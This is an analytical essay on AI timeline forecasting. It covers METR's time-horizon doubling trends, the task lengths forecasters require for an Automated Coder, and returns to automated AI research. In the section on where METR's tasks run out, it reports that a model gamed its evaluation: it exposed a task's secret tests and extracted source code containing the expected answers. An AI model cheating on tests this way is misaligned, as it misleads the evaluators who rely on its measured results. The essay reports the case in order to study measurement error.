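In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) announced a fairly steady exponential trend, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. If it continued, AI would be carrying out month-long projects by the end of the decade. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again:

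| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates before 2023) | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Forecasters who agree that the curve is exponential still have to decide how far back to fit it, and the choice can move a forecast by more than a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. A working month of 167 hours is five doublings further. AI would reach that horizon in mid-2028 at 196 days per doubling, and in early 2027 at 89 days.

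The two columns of doubling times come from mostly the same AI models, measured on different sets of tasks. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

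Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If METR overstated the length of every task twofold, for example, every model's horizon would be twice too long, but the time between doublings would stay the same.

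An error that grows with task length is more serious. Kokotajlo had noticed that more skilled people tended to do METR's longer tasks, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test whether this distorts the trend. Going from one-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks takes about nine doublings. If the people timed on the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those timed on the one-minute tasks, AI task length has really doubled about ten times, and the true doubling time is 10 percent shorter. If the difference in skill appears only among the longest tasks, the error mainly affects the results for the most recent models and could hide an acceleration.

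### When each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Model has a parameter for the shape of the time horizon curve, called the doubling difficulty growth factor. This factor is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon, divided by the number needed for the previous doubling. If the factor is 1, the horizon grows exponentially when developers add orders of magnitude at a steady rate. If it is below 1, each doubling takes fewer orders of magnitude than the last, and if it is above 1, each takes more.

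When Kwa varied this factor for METR, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved from 2028 to 2049. The model also allows values above 1, which can make the date arbitrarily late. Kokotajlo tried a value of exactly 1 with his other settings unchanged, and the forecast became 2034, five years later than before. When he also replaced the long-run doubling time with the roughly four months typical of recent models, the forecast was 2030. But he doubted that the other settings should stay the same, since a forecaster who changes the curve may also need to change the task length required for an Automated Coder.

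A simplified example in calendar time shows why the factor matters so much. Suppose the horizon is now five hours. On one path every doubling takes four months. On the other, the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so n doublings take

$$4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)^2 + \dots = 40\,(1 - 0.9^{n}) \text{ months.}$$

| Doublings | Time horizon | Steady path | Shortening path |
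|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 hours | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 6 | 320 hours | 24 months | 18.7 months |
| 12 | 20,480 hours (about ten working years) | 48 months | 28.7 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The steady and shortening paths complete their third doubling about one month apart and their twelfth 19 months apart. On the shortening path, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Raising the horizon required for the Automated Coder from a decade to a century delays its forecast date by more than a year on the steady path, but by only about three and a half months on the shortening one.

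METR would have trouble telling the two paths apart early on. After one year, the horizon has grown by a factor of 8 on the steady path and 10.4 on the shortening path, a difference of about 30 percent. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the true horizon might have been about half the estimate or 2.3 times the estimate. The two paths take about eighteen months to differ by a factor of 2.3. By then, the horizon is above 110 hours even on the steady path, and METR's suite has almost no tasks that long.

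Comparing several models helps since they share some of the error. But only a very good comparison could detect a gradual change in the doubling time, because METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

### The argument from an infinite horizon

Because the data provide so little evidence, the AI Futures Project argues for a faster-than-exponential curve on theoretical grounds. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential before it arrives.

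Intuitively, doublings might also get easier as tasks get longer. For a person, going from one-year projects to two-year projects probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. Planning, checking one's own work and recovering from mistakes are useful at many lengths, so longer tasks might stop being much harder for an AI that gets good enough at these skills.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because METR measures how often AI succeeds at a task, not whether it outperforms people. On research projects that take a person forty years, an AI might do better than any human and still fail most of the time. Its 50 percent horizon would then be below forty years. The AI Futures Project concedes that this is "confusing" and depends on how one interprets horizon lengths. A superhuman AI's horizon is certain to be infinite only if METR judges its success relative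 to people's, which would require counting how often people fail. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, the horizons of existing models rose by 28 to 47 percent.

Even with that definition, the argument doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. It is consistent with steady doubling until 2045 followed by a sudden jump, and with growth that has been faster than exponential since 2024. Forecasters have to choose how strong the effect is within the next few doublings, and their dates differ because of that choice.

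In 2025 a critic of the earlier *AI 2027* timelines model objected that many curves fit METR's points, each with a plausible rationale, but lead to very different forecasts. The critic's point was that a good fit to past data could not justify the model's particular curve. The model put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in September 2028 with an exponential curve and in January 2027 with a faster one.

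Kwa made a similar complaint about the newer model, arguing that the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. One of the model's developers replied that he basically agreed and wished there were a better way to ground such forecasts, and asked what Kwa would use instead. The question is fair, because a forecaster has to choose some curve, but the reply doesn't narrow the parameter. Kwa left time horizons out of his own model and looked to uplift for better estimates.

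Arguments over individual models have not settled the question either. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, another reader called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential line, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The reader did not see how any model that year could have eight times GPT-5's horizon. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The line was off by months, though METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. Someone who gave up on the faster curve because of GPT-5 would have had reason to reconsider within a year. However, an exponential trend with a short enough doubling time would also fit both models' results.

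### Rival explanations for the speed-up since 2024

METR's doubling times have become shorter, which could reflect a growth factor below 1, faster growth in effective compute, or both. The trend alone can't separate these because METR plots horizons against calendar time, while the growth factor is defined in terms of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year and then started growing thirteenfold, a doubling that used to take 196 days would take 123, even with a growth factor of exactly 1. To learn about the factor from the trend, a forecaster must first work out how much of the speed-up came from faster growth in effective compute.

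Kokotajlo thought at the end of 2025 that the most likely cause of the faster growth was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. AI companies began to expand it rapidly in 2024. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of the training compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Companies can't keep up increases of that size, so on this view the trend should return to roughly its old pace.

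Scores on other benchmarks began rising faster at about the same time, including ones that nobody expected to grow faster than exponentially, which gave him another reason to doubt that the growth factor was responsible. He still thought it possible, though unlikely, that METR's chart already showed the upturn that should, in theory, come a year or two before horizons become infinite.

*METR Time Horizons* gives much the same explanation for the rise in the growth rate from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The reinforcement learning explanation is easier to test than the infinite-horizon argument because it predicts a slowdown within a couple of years. Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown was more likely than not, but by November 2026 he was predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety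 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). There is little sign of a slowdown so far, though the period in which it was predicted has not ended.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker gave compute a larger role in a 2025 paper. Companies use compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress may depend on compute too. Because time horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates since 2019, they concluded that horizon growth should be proportional to compute growth. If compute then grew half as fast, each doubling of the horizon would take twice as long. Their equations rule out AI that keeps accelerating its own progress through better software alone, so they can't be used to argue against that possibility. Also, any two quantities that grow at constant rates will appear to grow in proportion, whether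 or not one causes the other.

The newest explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR staff examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

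Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Even the case for an acceleration depends on private data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that including Anthropic's internal models makes the whole line steeper. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That result is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate.

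If METR is right, time horizons could grow faster than exponentially even if each doubling stays equally hard. The AI Futures Model's research equations already include the effect of AI assistance. A forecaster who lowers the growth factor to match a steepening trend, and then lets the model add AI assistance, counts the same acceleration twice.

### Where METR's tasks run out

A fitted curve can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Few tasks exceed 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats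 horizons above that length as unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. If horizons double every four months, tasks at the edge of AI's ability become eight times longer each year, and METR has to pay for eight times as much working time to get the same number of human attempts. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have basically given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or heading for infinity.

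Cheating also makes task horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case the model hid code that exposed a task's secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

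A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model with the same curve as GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, but 15 of every 100 attempts succeed by cheating. If METR counts those as failures, the success rate drops to 35 percent. If the odds of success fall by the same proportion at every length, the 50 percent horizon shrinks by more than half. That difference of over one doubling is several times larger than the one-year gap between the steady and shortening paths.

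By September METR was also using other evidence. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of judging conceptual arguments. Such tasks can show whether a model is useful for AI research, but five are far too few to plot a curve of success against task length.

METR updated its work on time horizons on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but AI remains weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's researchers asked models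 to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's update is a better test of what AI can do, but it makes the trend in task length harder to interpret. If the longest tasks also require more judgment, a slowdown could mean that AI has trouble with the length of the tasks or with the judgment they require. To tell which, METR would need tasks of the same kind at many different lengths.

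Some forecasters get past the ceiling by converting another score into a time horizon. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. The writer Benjamin Todd applied the same approach to Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the most capable models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But the conversion assumes that every doubling takes the same number of points, so it can't be used to test whether doublings are getting easier.

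AI companies could also measure success on the work their own researchers do, which has no fixed ceiling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two groups gives a 50 percent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon on the same curves grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it fits Naam's finding that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. The curve became flatter because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the horizon's growth rate depends on the success rate a forecaster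 requires.

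## The task length that would count as transformative

A growth curve gives a time horizon for every future date, but a forecaster also has to decide which horizon is long enough to count as transformative. METR's data can't supply that number, because no AI has yet replaced a company's programmers, so nobody has been able to measure the horizon at which that happens. The AI Futures Project extends METR's trend and then guesses which coding horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo was still unsure whether an 80 percent horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years.

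### Published values

In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the task length he requires from three years to one. Lifland uses the same equations but requires a far longer task length for the same milestone. In an online exchange, Kwa gave Lifland's median as 125 years.

Lifland's earlier figure was lower. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave separate estimates of the task length required for a "superhuman coder", the milestone behind *AI 2027*. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months, with an 80 percent range from 16 hours to two working years. Lifland's was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

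To see how these differences affect the forecast date, suppose AI has a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR's suite can measure. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then 3.4 doublings away, and one working year (2,000 hours) is 7 doublings away. The table gives the waiting time if every doubling takes four months, and if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

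| Horizon requirement | Chosen by | Doublings from 16 hours | Steady doublings | Shortening doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Kokotajlo's low case | 3.4 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 months | Jurkovic, 2025 | 4.0 | 16 months | 14 months |
| 1 year | Kokotajlo, from early 2026 | 7.0 | 28 months | 21 months |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, before that | 8.6 | 34 months | 24 months |
| 10 years | Lifland, 2025 | 10.3 | 41 months | 26 months |
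| 100 years | Kokotajlo's high case | 13.6 | 54 months | 30 months |
| 125 years | Lifland, early 2026 | 13.9 | 56 months | 31 months |

If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, requiring 100-year tasks instead of one-month tasks delays the forecast date by almost three and a half years, although the requirement is 1,200 times longer. If it doubles every 196 days, its average since 2019, the delay is five and a half years. With four-month doublings, Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one moves the date about six months earlier, so a threefold disagreement between forecasters has little effect, but a thousandfold one is too large to ignore.

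A horizon requirement combines a choice of milestone, a success rate, and an allowance for how benchmark tasks differ from real work. It helps to consider these separately because only the last is mainly a question of fact.

### The milestone and the success rate

The AI Futures Project defines the Automated Coder without mentioning task length. An AI qualifies if a leading AI project could replace all its human programmers with it, using 5 percent of the project's compute, and still move as fast as it would with the human programmers and no AI. The standard for a superhuman coder is higher. Using 5 percent of its compute, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed a separate four months for the extra speed and lower cost.

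No measurement can show which of these milestones a forecaster should use. Neither is transformative AI, so a forecaster who wants a single horizon for transformative AI would have to choose a longer one or use tasks other than programming.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most work that takes people months involves other people. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or whether it could do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks in which the AI talks with a person several times, so the question has no right answer. Two forecasters could both set the transformative threshold at three years and mean different abilities.

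People don't have an obvious time horizon to use as the target either. The AI Futures Project points out that a poor programmer writes bad programs of any length, while a good one can write both short and long ones.

The requirements in the table are for an 80 percent success rate, while METR's 16-hour limit applies to horizons at a 50 percent success rate. On the curve fitted to METR's first results for GPT-5, the 80 percent horizon is a sixth of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon is a sixteenth, and the 99 percent horizon is about a three-hundredth. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who starts from a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has to add about 10 months to reach 16 hours at 80 percent reliability, 16 months at 90 percent, and 33 months at 99 percent.

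Lifland and Jurkovic chose an 80 percent success rate as a compromise. They thought an AI with skills as well balanced as a human team's might need a rate somewhat below 50 percent, but that the AI of 2025 had such uneven skills that it might need more than 90 percent. They expected a superhuman coder to be somewhere in between, and METR already published results for 80 percent.

One possible standard is the success rate of human professionals, which was only 61 percent of attempts in HCAST, the collection from which METR takes most of its tasks. Most of those tasks take hours or less. A company's programmers may well succeed less often on projects lasting years, in which case an AI could replace them without reaching 80 percent at that length. Researchers could measure how often people succeed on long projects, but how often an AI must succeed before it counts as a replacement depends partly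 on how much harm its failures do and how soon somebody notices them.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Lifland based his 10-year horizon for the superhuman coder on two estimates. He thought AI would need a horizon of about six months on real programming work, measured by how long the best people would take with strong incentives. He then estimated that this would correspond to 10 years on an extended version of METR's suite, if METR kept its way of timing people. The 20-fold increase allows for the difference between METR's measurements and real work. If the horizon doubles every four months, this allowance adds 17 months to the forecast.

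METR's tasks are easier than real work in ways unrelated to length. They are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope, and require little knowledge of anything outside the task. METR rates its tasks on 16 factors that make work messy. The average task has about three of these factors, and none has more than eight.

Jurkovic used these ratings to estimate how far AI lagged on messier tasks. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded about 60 percent of the time. An earlier model had passed that rate on tidier tasks 15 months before, in November 2023. On tasks longer than an hour, the lag was seven months, though AI succeeded on only about a tenth of the messy ones. Even METR's messier tasks are tidy compared with a research project, so the lag on real work could be longer.

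Lifland and Jurkovic also had a second model, which required a horizon of only about a month at first and then added time for each remaining difficulty. One of these was working from a vague description without ready-made tests. Jurkovic allowed three months of progress for it, Lifland six, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch 18. Lifland preferred this model because it made the differences explicit, but the estimates still differed.

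More recent estimates suggest that the type of task can matter more than its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one researcher's attempts to automate large software projects with early 2026 models. On programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he estimates that AI's 50 percent horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

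AI does well on the easy tasks because it can write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passes them. It also usually has a chance to fix bad decisions along the way. In two of the software projects, the AI completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On an AI research problem that was just as easy to check, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

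By March 2026, AI may have reached a horizon of between a month and several years on the easiest kind of task. That range includes Kokotajlo's requirement of one year, though at 50 percent reliability rather than the 80 he specifies. No Automated Coder existed by then, so a horizon requirement has to specify the kind of task as well as the length. According to the researcher, most of the work at AI companies isn't of the easiest kind, because it requires expensive experiments or good judgment.

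If his estimate for internal company tasks is right, Lifland's factor of 20 was too large. An AI with a six-month horizon on real work would then have a horizon of 12 to 18 months on METR's suite, close to Kokotajlo's current requirement. However, the estimate is one person's impression of current models. He doesn't see the gap growing quickly, but nobody has shown that it stays at a factor of two or three when tasks take months.

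Poor work can also pass automated tests. METR found that human maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. Some changes broke other code in the project, and some didn't really fix the bug. If maintainers rejected half of AI's passing work at every task length, its success rate could never exceed 50 percent, so it would have no 80 percent horizon. A fixed multiple like Lifland's could not correct for that, although maintainers reject some human work too.

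The difference is larger still for open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a rate, but researchers could estimate one by giving agents many such questions of different lengths and recording how often experts accept the answers. They could also have people attempt the same questions, judge all the work blind, and compare the two acceptance rates directly.

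### From a horizon to a share of the work

A sharp requirement also hides the fact that AI takes over some work long before it can do all of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts a time horizon into the share of AI research that AI can do. He needs four assumptions:

- The difficulty of a task is the time an expert needs for it.
- AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.
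- Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes, so a 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks.
- Above a certain length, the share of working hours in longer tasks follows a Pareto distribution, meaning that it falls by the same proportion each time the length doubles.

If α is the share that AI can do and h is its horizon, the share left to people is

$$1-\alpha = s_0\left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)^{-k}$$

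Here $h_0$ is the task length at which the Pareto distribution begins, $s_0$ is the share of hours spent on tasks longer than $h_0$, and the tail index k determines how quickly longer tasks become rarer. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the remaining human work by $2^{-k}$. Tadepalli's main estimate is k = 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60 percent of what is left. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation cuts the human share fiftyfold, which takes $\log_2(50)/k$ doublings.

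In his data, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 percent of the hours. With k = 1.31, that puts the halfway point at a horizon of about 5.4 hours. The last column of the table starts from this 5.4-hour horizon for all three values of k.

| k | Data used for the fit | Remaining work automated per doubling | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Time at four months each | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
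| 0.52 | METR tasks longer than one hour | 30% | 10.9 | 43 months | 10,000 hours |
| 1.31 | METR tasks longer than four hours | 60% | 4.3 | 17 months | 107 hours |
| 1.87 | Software developers' own tasks longer than four hours | 73% | 3.0 | 12 months | 44 hours |

The horizon for 99 percent automation is thus between about a week and five working years. That is a factor of more than 200, compared with a factor of 80 between Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates in 2025. But the wider range comes from a quantity that researchers can measure.

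The evidence so far gives a poor estimate of k, which sets how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli's main estimate rests on 15 tasks, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If task lengths truly followed a Pareto distribution, k would be the same wherever the fit begins, but it rises from 0.52 to 0.73 and then 1.31 as the starting point moves from one hour to two and then four. Long tasks may really become rare that quickly, or METR may have too few of them because they are expensive to time. If METR has too few, the true k is lower, and full automation is further away than the main estimate implies.

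METR's tasks are also a test suite, not a sample of researchers' daily work. On the main fit, an AI with a 16-hour horizon could already do 88 percent of the work, which is hard to believe of AI research. This doesn't weaken Tadepalli's argument about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, because that argument depends only on the rate at which human work shrinks. But a forecaster who wants a date for 99 percent automation also needs to know how much human work remains at a given horizon.

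Companies could check the distribution of task lengths by recording how long their projects take. Anthropic has done part of this. According to Tadepalli, it sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only totals. With the full ratings, outsiders could estimate the automated share directly and would hardly need time horizons.

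But the distribution also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. The estimate of 1.87 comes from developers who had been asked to split up any task that would take more than two hours, which removed most of the long ones. A ten-year research program could count as a single task or as a thousand short ones. Before measuring k, researchers have to agree on how to divide the work, and the division should still account for the difficulty of coordinating the pieces.

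Existing data contradict the assumption of a sharp cutoff. GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it fails some tasks far shorter than its horizon. If a curve of the same shape replaces the cutoff, the same task lengths with k = 1.31 require about nine doublings, instead of four, to get from half the work to 99 percent. Toward the end, most of the remaining human work consists of shorter tasks that AI sometimes gets wrong. Retrying would help wherever people can spot the failures with little effort. Redwood Research's results also count against a sharp cutoff, because tasks of equal length can differ enormously in difficulty for AI.

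Kwa's model for METR has no horizon requirement. The share of work that is automated follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, approaching 100 percent without reaching it. Kwa instead had to choose how much effective compute must increase to raise that share from 50 to 73 percent, and his range is 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Going from 50 to 99 percent would then take between a thousandfold and about a 240-millionfold increase, which at his initial growth rate means between just under three years and seven and a half years. To narrow the range, he suggests, among other options, combining time horizons with a correction for real work, so the gap between benchmarks and real work matters in his model too.

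In the exchange with Lifland, Kwa instead inferred a horizon from the share of work automated. He started with the AI Futures Model's estimate that AI at the start of 2026 was worth having 1.6 times as many programmers. In his own model, this means that AI had automated 37.5 percent of the work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20 percent and the S-shaped curve held, AI would automate 95 percent of AI research at a horizon of 14 years. He argued that Lifland's 125 years therefore looked too long.

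Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or the curve it follows. He also corrected the uplift estimate from 1.6 to 1.8. Using 1.8 in Kwa's calculation, with everything else unchanged, reduces the horizon from 14 years to about one. The correction strengthens Kwa's case against 125 years, but it also shows that the exact answer is unreliable, because a small difference between two estimates of uplift changed the required horizon by a factor of 13.

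### Why the requirement depends on the growth curve

Kwa's calculation assumed that horizons grow exponentially. With another curve, the same horizon may represent a different level of ability, so a forecaster can't choose one required horizon and use it with several curves.

The AI Futures Project suggests a natural definition in which an AI has a horizon of length X if a company does better to hire a person for tasks much longer than X and use the AI for tasks much shorter than X. This comparative definition is the one that leads to infinite horizons. A forecaster who expects steady exponential growth may therefore need another, such as METR's, which depends only on how often the AI succeeds.

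An AI that outperforms a company's programmers on their longest projects could still have a horizon much shorter than those projects under METR's definition, but not under the comparative one. The same milestone may therefore require a longer horizon under the comparative definition.

Kokotajlo got 2030 for the Automated Coder when he tried exponential growth with four-month doublings and kept the horizon requirement at three years. Lowering the requirement to one month, the low end of the range he asked about, would have brought the date forward by up to 21 months.

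## The returns to automated research

A horizon requirement gives a date at which AI can take over programming. Once AI can take over research as well, its rate of improvement depends largely on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. If it is, AI progress could keep accelerating even with compute and human labor fixed, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

Researchers can estimate r from past improvements in AI software. Most estimates divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Both rates are hard to measure, and published values of r fall on both sides of 1.

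### The Jones equation

The equation behind r comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

$$g_A = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here E is research input, β the growing difficulty of finding ideas and λ the payoff from simultaneous effort. Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side must then be constant too, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas has to cancel the growth in research input exactly. The difficulty grows at the rate $\beta g_A$ and the effect of the extra input at the rate $\lambda g_E$, where $g_E$ is the growth rate of research input. Setting these equal gives

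$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

The growth rates are logarithmic, so something that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, r is 1.10 divided by ln 2 (0.69), or 1.6. A researcher can calculate r without knowing k, λ or β.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. That rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and falls if λ is smaller (r below 1). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that this treats thinking as the only input to research, although experiments also need compute.

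*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a small example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Tripling the work for each doubling corresponds to an r of 0.63, and increasing it by half corresponds to an r of 1.7.

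Software can't improve without limit, so r must eventually fall. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over research. They lower r by a fixed amount each time efficiency doubles, until r reaches zero at the limit.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, efficiency grows about thirtyfold within a year, even though each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last.

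Small differences in r near the threshold of 1 can soon lead to large differences in progress. If the first doubling takes a month, the limit is far away, and λ is 1, then a year brings about 9 doublings when r is 0.9 and about 21 when r is 1.1. If λ is 0.4, the totals are about 10 and 14. When the true value of r is close to 1, an estimate therefore has to be very accurate to be of much use to a forecaster.

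### How fast algorithms improve

The numerator of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. A researcher who had worked on some of the estimates of this rate reviewed them in Epoch AI's newsletter. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given prediction error fell about threefold a year. Another study by Ho and others, published in 2025, used a score that combines many benchmarks and got higher figures. Aaron Scher measured how fast the compute needed to reach particular scores fell.

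The last column below divides each growth rate by Tadepalli's estimate for research input, which grows about 2.4-fold a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Range | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 1.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3.5x | 2x to 40x | 1.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10x | 2x to 400x | 2.7 |
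| Scher, 2025 | 16x | 2x to 200x | 3.2 |

All five central estimates put r above 1, but every range includes growth slower than 2.4x, which would put it below.

Differences in method explain part of the spread. Scher's approach fits a line through the models that reached a given score, which are so few that the result can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute to train. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 240-million-fold improvement. Ho's approach fits one equation to many models, but in one of his papers it treated all companies as having equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

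With a fixed score, researchers also measure how quickly developers catch up with a level somebody has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train. The usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. At the frontier there is no better model to copy, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the best AI can improve. But distillation can't fully explain the high measured rates, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

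Measuring algorithmic progress at a low fixed level of performance can instead give a slow rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is only about 2.5-fold a year.

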